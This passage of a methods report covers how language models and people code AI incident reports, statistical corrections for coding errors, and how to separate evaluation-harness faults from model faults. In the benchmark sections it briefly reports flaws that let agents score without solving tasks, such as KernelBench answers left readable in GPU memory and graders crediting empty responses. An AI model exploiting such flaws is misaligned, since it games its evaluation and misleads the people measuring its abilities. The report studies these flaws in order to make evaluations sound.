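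He also had a person independently classify 55 parts of instructions, five from each of the larger categories. Kappa was 0.71 between the person and Claude and 0.72 between the person and GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.81 between the models. The lower agreement may be partly because the small sample gave rare categories as much weight as common ones. The models may also have shared some readings of the codebook that the person did not.

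### Why two models can share an error

Comparing two models is much cheaper than hiring people, but it tests validity only if the models make different mistakes. With two categories, such as malfunction and misuse, two coders who are both wrong about a report necessarily agree on it. The more often this happens, the less their agreement shows about validity.

Suppose two models label 1,000 incidents and each is right about 900 of them. A person then settles every disagreement correctly.

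| How far the errors overlap | Incidents on which the models agree | Wrong labels left after the person has settled every disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 820 | 10 |
| Half of each model's errors are shared | 900 | 50 |
| All errors are shared | 1,000 | 100 |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The more errors they share, the more often they agree and the fewer mistakes the person finds. Someone who saw only the agreement would probably trust the last pair most.

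There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several hundred models' answers to test questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Models with shared characteristics agreed more, and so did more accurate models. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a link between them.

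Adding more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

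These rates come from exam questions and may differ a lot for incident reports. Still, if models all tend to code carelessness as misuse, they would make the same mistake in every report about a careless user.

DISC is exposed to this risk because both of its coders are Claude models. They also read the same packet, which includes the database curators' entries. Under the codebook, they must check those entries rather than copy them, but a mistaken entry could still mislead both. Two Claude models also checked the matches between incidents and companies' earlier risk warnings, and one of them, Opus 5.5, had assigned the risk labels that produced those matches.

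The comparison with a human coder is therefore the most valuable evidence for DISC's labels, even though it covers only 100 incidents. Using another company's model as the second coder would be an easy improvement. It would probably reduce shared errors but not remove them, so people should also check a random sample of the incidents on which the models agree.

### How the choice of model can change a conclusion

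Even a fairly accurate model can lead a study to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a database adds 1,000 incidents a year. In the first year, 400 involve deliberate misuse and 50 involve careless misuse, and in the second year, 350 and 150 do. Total misuse has risen from 450 to 500. A model that labels careless misuse as malfunction but makes no other mistakes would show a fall from 400 to 350, even though it labels 95% of incidents correctly in the first year and 85% in the second. A model that counts careless misuse as misuse would show the rise.

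In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often conclusions based on language models' labels differ from those based on the original human labels. They repeated 37 text-coding tasks from published social science studies, using 18 models and several prompts. They then used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

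Even with the best models tested, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, and with the smallest models about half were. Missing a real difference was more common than finding one that didn't exist. The error rate was highest, approaching 70%, when the result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and more accurate models made fewer errors, so the rate is probably lower today. But accuracy explained only about 8% of the variation in risk, while the task explained 21%. The risk was also unrelated to how well human coders had agreed, so a team can't assume that a model will give sound results just because people applied the codebook consistently.

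Baumann and colleagues also show that someone could deliberately manipulate results by choosing among the models and a handful of differently worded prompts. Such choices could produce a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses in which no real difference existed, hide 98% of the real differences, and reverse the direction of 68%. A company that wanted to show that its incidents were mostly misuse could try several prompts and publish the most convenient result, and its methods would look normal.

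Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model, prompt and settings in advance and report every combination they tried. Researchers counting incidents could also code a sample with two or three reasonable prompts and publish the range of results. If malfunctions outnumber misuse with every prompt, readers can be more confident in that finding.

A small amount of human coding can also produce fewer false findings than a lot of machine coding. Baumann and colleagues found a false difference in about 10% of cases using only 100 human labels, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. However, a sample of 100 will miss many real differences.

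### When a model may replace a person

A kappa of 0.70 between a model and a person may be excellent on a difficult question and poor on an easy one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposed a test of whether a model is good enough to replace a human coder. It leaves out each human coder in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining coders about as well as the omitted coder did. The test requires the same people to code every item, which is often impractical.

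Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their test needs at least three human labels for each item, but they can come from different people. It works as follows:

1. Software draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each.
2. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels.
3. It replaces one of the three labels for each item with the model's and calculates alpha again.
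4. It repeats this many times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha rises, stays the same or falls by less than a set margin.

The margin depends on how much people disagree. By default, replacing a person with the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so alpha with the model has to stay above 0.56. If alpha among people is 0.90, alpha with the model has to stay above 0.89. The model therefore has to meet a stricter standard on questions that people find easy.

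Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. Success depended mainly on the dataset, so a good result on one coding task is weak evidence that the same model can code incidents.

None of the incident studies reports a result from this test. MIT used two human coders, as did de Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, and DISC's check used one, so all three had too few labels per incident to run it. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. At three labels per item, that is 300 human labels for one field, a modest amount of work for a database with thousands of incidents.

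Passing the test would show that the model preserves what the human coders have in common, including any mistakes they share. The test requires some agreement among the human coders, and Omar and colleagues advise against using it when the coders' alpha is below 0.2. If misuse is rare, the team will need a larger sample or one that deliberately includes more misuse cases, as with any measure of agreement.

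## Correcting counts for coding errors

A model can pass every agreement test and still produce a wrong total, because its false positives seldom cancel out its false negatives. Suppose a language model codes 1,000 random reports from a large database and labels 300 of them misuse. To audit the labels, people code another 200 random reports from the same database without seeing the model's labels, and settle their disagreements.

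| | Model: misuse | Model: not misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: misuse | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| People: not misuse | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 57 | 143 | 200 |

The model labels 177 of the 200 reports correctly (88.5%), and its kappa with the human labels is 0.71. But it labels 57 reports as misuse, compared with 50 in the human labels, because it wrongly labels 15 reports as misuse and misses eight that are.

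Two rates describe these errors. **Sensitivity** is the share of true misuse cases that the model labels as misuse, here 42/50 = 0.84. **Specificity** is the share of other cases that the model does not label as misuse, here 135/150 = 0.90.

### How the error depends on the true share

The same model can overcount or undercount, depending on how common misuse is.

| True misuse cases in 1,000 reports | Cases the model catches | False alarms | Model's count |
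|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 95 | 137 |
| 250 | 210 | 75 | 285 |
| 385 | 323 | 62 | 385 |
| 800 | 672 | 20 | 692 |

When misuse is rare, the model can raise false alarms on many other reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the share of misuse at which false alarms and missed cases cancel. They write about language models that grade other models' answers, but the same arithmetic applies here. The share equals the false alarm rate divided by the sum of the false alarm and miss rates, here 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.16), or about 38%. The model overcounts misuse when the true share is below this level and undercounts it when the share is above.

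Coding errors also distort trends. If misuse doubled from 50 cases to 100, the model's count would rise by only 27%, from 137 to 174.

### Two ways to correct the count

The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which its two inventors published in 1978 for medical screening tests, works backwards from the error rates. If t is the true share of misuse, the model's labels consist of the true cases it catches and the false alarms it raises:

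0.30 = 0.84 × t + 0.10 × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives 0.20 / 0.74, or 27.0%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the general formula the same way:

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The difference estimator is simpler and adds the average human-minus-model difference in the audit to the model's rate. People found misuse in 25.0% of audited reports and the model flagged it in 28.5%, a difference of −3.5 percentage points. Adding this to the model's 30.0% gives 26.5%.

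Both methods treat the audit's human labels as the truth, so neither can remove a mistake that the people and the model share.

Rogan-Gladen assumes that the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the audit and the main sample, while the difference estimator assumes the same average error, which also depends on how common misuse is. Suppose the team reused an old audit set in which 100 of the 200 reports were misuse. With the same error rates, the model would label 94 of the 200 as misuse. The difference estimator would then add three points and give 33%, but Rogan-Gladen would still give 27%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason.

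That advantage disappears if the team picks audit reports by the model's label, a natural choice when misuse is rare. Suppose it audits 100 reports that the model labelled misuse and 100 that it did not, and people find 74 misuse cases in the first group and six in the second. Putting those 200 reports straight into the formulas gives 20% with the difference estimator and 12% with Rogan-Gladen. The team should instead apply each group's rate to the main sample: 300 × 0.74 + 700 × 0.06 = 264 cases, or 26.4%.

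Comparing years or databases requires a separate audit of each. Suppose the true share of misuse is 25% in two successive years, but the model's specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.85 because it mislabels a new kind of story as misuse. Correcting the second year's share with the first year's audit would give 30%, and the team would report an increase when the true share had not changed.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this while comparing two models' answers to test questions. In biology, one grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 on one model's answers, barely better than guessing, and to 1.38 on the other's. There, a correction that used a shared audit put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity + specificity − 1 for every group, because the correction divides any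 mismatch between audits by that number, so a smaller number produces a larger error.

### How to get an interval

The corrected share has two sources of uncertainty, the main sample and the audit. For Rogan-Gladen, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁) / (se + sp − 1)

Here p is the labelled share among the n main reports, t is the corrected share, and se and sp are sensitivity and specificity. The audit has m₁ misuse cases and m₀ others. In the example, the standard error of t is √(0.00021 + 0.00032 + 0.00020) / 0.74 = 0.036, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of t.

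For the difference estimator, the team scores each audited report +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct label. The variance of those scores is 0.114, so the standard error is √(0.114/200 + 0.21/1000) = 0.028.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | 25.0% | 19.0% to 31.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 27.0% | 19.9% to 34.2% |
| Difference estimator | 26.5% | 21.0% to 32.0% |

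So with Rogan-Gladen, the team gets a wider interval by using the model's 1,000 labels than by ignoring them. Lee and colleagues found a similar result when they tested seven models as graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. No model's corrected estimate had a lower variance than human labels alone. The variance would be lower with more accurate models.

These intervals describe the whole database. If the 200 audited reports had come from among the 1,000, and the team only wanted the count for those 1,000, it would already know the correct codes for a fifth of them, and the difference estimator's interval would shrink to about 22% to 31%.

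The simple Rogan-Gladen interval can be too narrow when the audit is small. Flor, Weiß and colleagues tested several intervals on almost a million simulated datasets in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (2020). The traditional intervals contained the true share much less often than they should have, but a Bayesian interval and one by Lang and Reiczigel did well. Lee and colleagues use the Lang-Reiczigel interval, which adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count before applying the formula. In the example, it gives 19.9% to 34.7%.

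Teams that would rather not use formulas can bootstrap the interval. Software draws 1,000 reports from the main sample and 200 from the audit, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the corrected share. It repeats this several thousand times, and the range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

If many reports come from one source, the software should draw them as a block. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, realised harm occurred in 24% of the records in which a generative system acted. The interval is 20% to 29% if the records are treated as independent, and 15% to 38% if records from the same website are drawn as a block.

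### Prediction-powered inference

The difference estimator comes from survey sampling. It is the simplest case of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed for machine learning in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). An analyst calculates the answer from the model's labels as if they were all correct, uses the human-labelled sample to estimate the error in that answer, and subtracts it. The answer can be a share, as here, a median, or a regression coefficient, such as one measuring how strongly severity is related to the type of system.

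The method doesn't require an accurate model. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions reduce precision but don't make the interval invalid, provided nobody used the audited data to build the model. So the audited sample can't include reports used to tune the prompt here either.

Good model predictions can greatly reduce the number of human labels a study needs. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human-labelled images with a model's predictions and 449 without them. The reduction was much smaller in a study of gene expression, from 900 labels to 764.

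Bad predictions can still make the original method less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the model's labels. In the example, the share of incidents the model labelled as misuse was 1.5 points higher in the main sample than in the audit. The team adds a fraction of that difference to the human estimate of 25.0%. Adding all of it would give the difference estimator's 26.5%. A fraction of about 0.57 minimises the variance here, giving an estimate of 25.9% and an interval of 21.2% to 30.5%, the narrowest so far.

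*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the difference estimator has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the model is perfect. With 40 to 50 human labels from Chatbot Arena, the average Rogan-Gladen interval was 76 to 96 percentage points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for *PPI++*.

Lee and colleagues' objection is still valid, but it concerns audits whose mix of cases differs from the main sample. A team that can audit a random sample of its own database should use the weighted method, or the difference estimator if it wants to do the calculation by hand. The difference estimator also works easily with more than two categories, because the corrected shares still add up to 100%. Teams that have to borrow an audit from elsewhere can use Rogan-Gladen, but they need a reason to think the audit's error rates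 apply to their own data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used Rogan-Gladen to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and calls this assumption plausible but untested for one of its groups.

The size of the audit depends mainly on how often the model is wrong. If the model in the example had coded a very large database, an interval of ±3 points would require about 490 audited reports with the difference estimator and 800 with human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the size of the audit.

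### The trap with rare categories

Suppose the same model codes 1,000 reports from another source and labels 100 of them misuse. With a specificity of 90%, it would produce about 100 false alarms if none of the reports involved misuse. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is therefore zero, and all 100 labels could be wrong.

They could also include many real cases of misuse, because the audit measured specificity on only 150 reports. The 95% interval for specificity runs from about 84% to 94%. At 94%, about 50 of the 1,000 reports would be misuse.

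If the model had labelled only 80 reports, the formula would give −2.7%. Analysts usually replace a negative share with zero, but the negative figure is worth reporting. It may be due to chance, or the audit's error rates may not apply to this source.

Epidemiologists ran into this problem in April 2020, when a study in Santa Clara County, California, tested 3,330 volunteers for COVID-19 antibodies and got 50 positive results, or 1.5%. The test had given correct results for 368 of 371 samples known to be negative, which suggests a false positive rate of 0.8%. But that estimate was based on only three errors, so the real rate could easily have been 1.5%, enough to explain every positive result. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) reports that the team then collected specificity results on 2,953 more samples. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), which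 used a validation set of 401 negative samples, also found that a prevalence of zero was plausible.

A single error can matter even more in a small audit. Edwards and colleagues corrected an estimate of HIV prevalence from a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive. They estimated the test's specificity from 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that one false positive, the estimate would have been 5.7%.

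Incident coders can remove the false alarms without a formula by reading all 100 reports that the model labelled misuse. They can then sample the other 900 for missed cases, as they would after screening. Epidemiologists often lack this option.

Missed cases make counts too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model that checked automated customer transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. As a rough illustration, if such a checker flagged 10% of cases, the true share with defects could be between 29% and 56%.

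### The OWASP correction

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* applied a correction to a real incident collection. Three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each labeled 6,639 incidents, each as one of 20 security risks or "out of scope". The analysts recorded whether all three labels matched, only two matched, or none did.

Much of the confusion came from overlapping categories. A deepfake video that spreads political lies is both misinformation and weaponised abuse of AI, and it may also have got past a filter designed for text. The models also confused attacks that expose a system's hidden instructions with attacks that override them, since attackers often do one to do the other.

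The analysts measured precision, the share of a category's labels that are correct, and recall, another name for sensitivity. Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection (text that makes a model ignore its instructions) down to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that models search. In its simplest form, the correction is:

corrected count = labels × precision / recall

With the precision of 0.737 and recall of 0.84 from the audit of 200 reports, the corrected count would be 300 × 0.737 / 0.84 = 263 cases of misuse. The study says at one point that categories with low precision get large upward corrections, but low precision lowers a count, and only missed cases, which reduce recall, can raise it.

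The analysts used a Bayesian version, drawing 16,000 sets of plausible values and ranking the risks in each. Prompt injection had a median rank of 12th (90% interval 4th to 18th), and misinformation had a median rank of 2nd (90% interval 1st to 5th). Security practitioners had ranked prompt injection 1st and misinformation 13th.

The study doesn't list the ranks before and after correction side by side, so it's hard to judge the effect of the correction alone. The main classifier's ranking already correlated at 0.918 with the ranking from 1,200 human-checked incidents, which suggests that the correction changed the sizes of the counts more than their order. But the single reviewer who made those checks had often switched to the models' labels.

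The correction is weakest for the 342 incidents from news reports. Nobody had measured precision on them, so the analysts assumed it could be anything from 0 to 100%. For 16 of the 20 categories they had no recall figure either and assumed about 1%, which on its own would multiply a count by about 100. Misinformation's high rank depends heavily on these news reports, so its narrow interval is less reliable than it looks.

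The official list gave the practitioners' vote three times the weight of the incident data, and prompt injection stayed first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh. OWASP says there are few prompt injection incidents because companies work hard to stop them. That may be right, but correcting for coding errors can't test it, because an audit covers only reported incidents.

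### Bounds for cases that nobody can settle

An audit can't settle how to code a report when the auditors don't know the answer either. Suppose they had coded ten of the 150 reports as "not misuse" only because they had to choose a code. The team can run the correction twice, and the difference estimator gives 26.5% with those ten coded as "not misuse" and 31.5% with all ten coded as misuse. The answer for this sample lies within that range, however each of the ten should have been coded.

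These bounds are not a confidence interval. A larger audit would make the estimate of each bound more precise, but the gap between them would remain without better evidence or a clearer rule.

Bounds need more care when the ambiguous label determines which records belong in the denominator. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, for example, 113 records had a debatable causal role. The group in which the agent acted has a 33% share of realised harm, which barely changes if all 113 are excluded from the group. If all were included, the share would be about 36%, judging from the published figures.

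More extreme results than these two are possible. The registry's share of agent-action records with realised harm is lowest, at 27%, if debatable records are counted as agent action only when they involved no realised harm, and highest, at 42%, if they are counted only when they did. Every doubtful case is unlikely to follow either pattern, but the claim that fewer than half of agent-action records involve realised harm holds however the 113 debatable records are assigned. The claim that fewer than a third do depends on the assignment.

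## Telling a faulty evaluation harness from a faulty model

People who test AI models face a version of the malfunction-or-misuse question, with the model as the user and the test software as the tool. Suppose an AI agent has to change an airline booking, but its call to the booking tool returns an error and the evaluation harness records a failed task. The tool may have been down, or the agent may have sent the wrong booking number. The task may have been impossible because the booking was not in the test database. Or the agent may have made the change another way after the error, without the grader recognising it. Only the wrong booking number is the model's fault, but the score is the same in all four cases.

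Testers have a big advantage over people who code news reports, because they can usually run the failed task again.

### Four tests for a failed run

| Test | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same call outside the agent | Whether the tool accepts that call now | Whether the tool was working during the original run |
| Run a known correct solution through the harness | Whether the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one right answer | Whether the grader accepts other right answers, or rejects wrong ones |
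| Repeat the task on fresh infrastructure | Whether the model fails less often with a clean setup | What caused any single failure |
| Read the transcript | What the model asked for, and what it did after an error | Faults that the harness did not log |

For the first test, the tester restores the database or files to their state when the agent made the call, then copies the exact call from the log and sends it to the tool. It helps to send a second call that has worked before. If the second call works and the agent's call fails, the agent probably got the call wrong. If both fail, the tool is broken. If the agent's call now works, the tool may have been temporarily down, or the harness may have changed the call before passing it on.

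*cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard, gives examples of harnesses changing the model's tool calls. A Gemini model asked to scroll down by five clicks, and its harness scrolled up by 600. The harness for Qwen3.5 carried out the first of several tool calls and silently dropped the rest. The testers found these faults by comparing the model's response with the input that reached the application. The same comparison can show that the model was at fault, as when a model described a triple-click but sent a double-click.

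For the second test, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every benchmark come with an automatic solver. Its Agentic Benchmark Checklist separates two requirements. Task validity means that a model can solve a task if and only if it has the skill in question. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the model solved the task. If a correct solution fails, the benchmark does not meet one or the other requirement. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a similar precaution. The benchmark contains 500 real software bugs, but Epoch scores models on only the 484 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

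A correct solution that passes is weaker evidence, because a grader that accepted everything would accept it too. The tester should also submit a wrong answer and run an agent that does nothing. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the time, more often than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks involve requests for forbidden changes, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

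The third test needs several runs in each setup. If a model solves a task 70% of the time, it has a 70% chance of passing the run after a failure, even if nobody has repaired anything. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one setup, the model MiniMax M3 solved 63% of software tasks in an average run but 82% at least once in four runs. A fresh setup can also expose a false pass. For example, the benchmark KernelBench had left correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where agents could read them.

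Transcripts matter even when nothing crashed. Zhang and colleagues tested the model Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a set of office tasks lasting several simulated days, with four agent harnesses (the part of the software that connects the model to its tools). They measured how often a run ended normally and left output the grader could read, whether or not it was correct.

| Agent harness | Runs that ended normally | Average score |
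|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 12 |
| Pi CLI | 99% | 12 |
| OpenCode | 88% | 70 |
| DeepAgents | 53% | 59 |

A tester who compared the setups only by crashes would have chosen the two worst. The researchers then searched the transcripts for places where the model had planned an action but sent neither an action nor any text. They found this in 41% of the runs with Pi CLI, 7% with Codex CLI and none with the other two. Most of the gap between the harnesses must have another cause, because within each harness the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others.

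### Coding the result

After the four tests, the coder chooses one of four codes:

- **Harness fault:** the tool, the environment, the task or the grader failed, and the model made no mistake that mattered.
- **Model fault:** the harness worked, and the model made the mistake.
- **Both:** the harness failed and the model also made a mistake that mattered, such as trusting a reply that was obviously garbled.
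- **Undetermined:** the evidence does not settle it.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, applied a similar scheme to 1,196 failures of AI agents that developers had discussed on GitHub. In their running example, a failed tool call is "agentic" if the agent made up an argument, "non-agentic" if an outside service was down, and perhaps "mixed" if the service sent a malformed reply and the agent did not check it. They coded 618 failures as agentic, 568 as non-agentic and 10 as mixed. The two most common specific types were a broken outside tool or service (315) and an agent misusing a tool (178). A single "tool failure" category would have combined them, even though they need different repairs.

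Their "mixed" code also covers cases where the evidence does not point to a single main source. In each of those ten failures, both sides may have been at fault, or nobody may have been able to explain the failure. This is a good reason to code "both" and "undetermined" separately.

| Comparison | GitHub failures | Failures described in research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, on who or what was responsible | 0.71 | 0.79 |
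| Two people, on the specific type of failure | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| A person and a language model, on the specific type | 0.81 | 0.72 |

These are all Cohen's kappas. The second person coded 150 GitHub failures and 80 from papers blind. If both people used the labels at the overall rates, 0.71 means they agreed on about 85% of the GitHub cases, which is good for a question about responsibility. The 150 cases probably included only one or two mixed failures, too few to measure how well people agree on that code. In a pilot, before the team clarified the boundaries between codes, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

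DeepSeek-V3.1's labels for the GitHub types matched the first annotator's more closely than the second annotator's did. This may be only weak evidence of the model's accuracy, because the team also used a language model to suggest candidate labels, and these suggestions could have drawn the first annotator's labels towards DeepSeek-V3.1's.

Evaluations allow a better check on validity because testers can create faults on purpose. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that injects ten kinds of fault into an agent's environment, such as a failed tool, a slow reply or corrupted output, and also runs each input without a fault. The model and the task stay the same, so the correct code for each run is known in advance. A team could mix a few dozen such runs into its coders' work and count how many the coders get right.

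Bajaj sorted AI failures into six classes by the part of the system that failed. Using these classes, two coders classified 20 cases identically. The table covers only the 36 incidents from public sources. A failure was "silent" if no alert went off and people found it through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

| Class | What failed | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | The model's output changed without any announced update | 4 | 50% |
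| Infrastructure | The servers and services that deliver the output | 4 | 0% |
| Integration | The link between model and application, including prompts, document search and tool calls | 10 | 40% |
| Evaluation | The tests or monitoring that should have caught a problem | 5 | 100% |
| Safety and compliance | The output broke a law or policy | 13 | 62% |
| Operational | Alerts, procedures or the handover to the right team | 0 | No cases |

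The median evaluation failure took 720 hours to detect, compared with two hours for infrastructure failures. Slower detection is believable because a broken test doesn't trigger an alert about its own fault, but the 100% figure follows partly from Bajaj's definition of evaluation failures as ones that existing measurements miss. The classes also don't separate harness faults from model faults. "Integration" includes both an out-of-date search index, which is a software fault, and a tool call that the model made up.

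### Graders that pass failures and fail passes

A harness can run perfectly and still produce a wrong score if its grader makes a mistake. The grader can accept a failed run (a false pass) or reject a successful one (a false failure).

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, measured both kinds of error in language models that grade agents using phone apps. Two to four people independently labelled each of 931 recorded runs as a success or failure, with average pairwise agreement of 88%, and then resolved their disagreements. The automatic verdicts matched the final labels 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the grading method and the model behind it.

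The researchers then examined the runs that at least four of five grading methods got wrong.

| Model behind the graders | False failures | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7 | 71 |

GPT-5-mini most often relied too much on the last screenshot and overlooked that the agent had finished the task earlier. Qwen typically accepted half-finished work or results that broke a condition, such as a parking lot that wasn't the nearest one. Only 22 runs appear in both rows, so most of these errors came from the choice of grader rather than from the difficulty of the run.

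These are the hardest cases, so they don't give overall error rates, and both models date from 2025. But a team that changed its grader from GPT-5-mini to Qwen could see scores rise even if its agents had not improved. The team could not detect this problem from the graders' accuracy alone. On one subset of tasks, GPT-5.2 and Qwen were each right 88.8% of the time, yet 94% of the runs that GPT-5.2 passed were real successes, compared with 80% for Qwen.

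Graders that run software tests make the same two errors. Zhu and colleagues checked ten widely used agent benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and in task validity in seven. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them.

### How far harness faults move scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six different limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors, often because the system killed the run after a brief spike in memory use. Tripling the limits cut this to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance would explain. Most of the crashed runs were not on course for a correct solution anyway.

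Removing the limits cut errors to 0.5% and raised the score 6 points above its level under the strictest limits. The score rose by almost 4 points between triple limits and no limits, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra resources must therefore have made some tasks easier, as well as preventing crashes.

One task in that study is hard to classify. Some models install a large set of standard data science packages and, under tight limits, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models use a leaner approach. A sensible rule is to follow the published limits, much as incident coders follow the provider's stated purpose. If the model had all the resources the benchmark specified, the crash is a model fault. This rule works only if the benchmark publishes both the guaranteed amount of memory and the limit at which the system stops a run, as Anthropic recommends.

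Timeouts can also come from either the harness or the model. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 5 timed out in 46% of runs with one agent harness and in 12% to 13% with three others, so the model alone can't explain the timeouts. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that moving OpenAI models from one agent harness to another lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and that allowing more time closed the gap. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since set an eight-hour limit for every task in version 4.0. Leading models now rarely or never reach it, but Sonnet 5 sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the chunks of text that models process) on its full run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, so the model seems a more likely cause of those timeouts.

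| Source | What differed or was faulty | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Memory and processor limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points |
| Anthropic | Five times the memory on SWE-bench | 1.5 points |
| Buchanan and colleagues | Repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 12 points |
| Buchanan and colleagues | The agent harness | Up to 29.9 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent harness, for Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark | 58 points |
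| Zhu and colleagues | Incomplete tests of correctness in KernelBench | 31 points too high |

These are mostly the largest effects each study found, so a typical benchmark score is probably less distorted. Faults also distort comparisons less when they affect every model alike. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired the 28 tasks, scores rose but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed (rank correlation 0.96). Changing the agent harness is more serious because it can reverse a ranking. On the software tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 36% to 31% with Codex CLI but lost 32% to 63% with OpenCode.

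Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of score gaps below 3 points unless they know that both models ran with the same setup. For results from different agent harnesses, that threshold seems far too low.

### Correcting the score

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. The team investigates the 40 failures, finds that the harness caused 10 of them, and removes those tasks. It then checks the passes and finds that the grader accepted six wrong answers.

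| What the team has audited | Real passes | Valid tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Failures only | 60 | 90 | 67% |
| Failures and passes | 54 | 90 | 60% |

The first and last scores are equal only by coincidence. Auditing failures can raise a score but cannot lower it, so a team that audits only failures will tend to overstate the model's ability, even if it codes every failure correctly. This is tempting because developers have good reason to look into a failure and little reason to question a success.

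Checking every pass may take too long, but a random sample can give an estimate of how many are false. If two of 20 sampled passes are false, the best estimate is six among all 60. The 95% interval runs from two to 16, so the score could be anywhere from 49% to 64%. The sample should be larger if the result matters.

Removing the 10 faulty tasks is also only a stopgap, because it assumes that the model would have passed them at the same rate as the rest. Anthropic's crashed runs suggest that it often wouldn't. Repairing the harness and rerunning those tasks is better. If the model then passed two of the 10, its score would be 56%. Without new runs, the team knows only that the score would have been between 54% and 64%.

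Some repairs don't require a new run. If the grader rejected a correct answer, the team can regrade the saved answer and count it as a pass. Terminal-Bench's version numbers reflect how much work a change requires. Testers must rerun the models if the agent's environment or the tasks change, but they only have to regrade the old runs if the grader changes, and they can reuse the old results if only the documentation changes.

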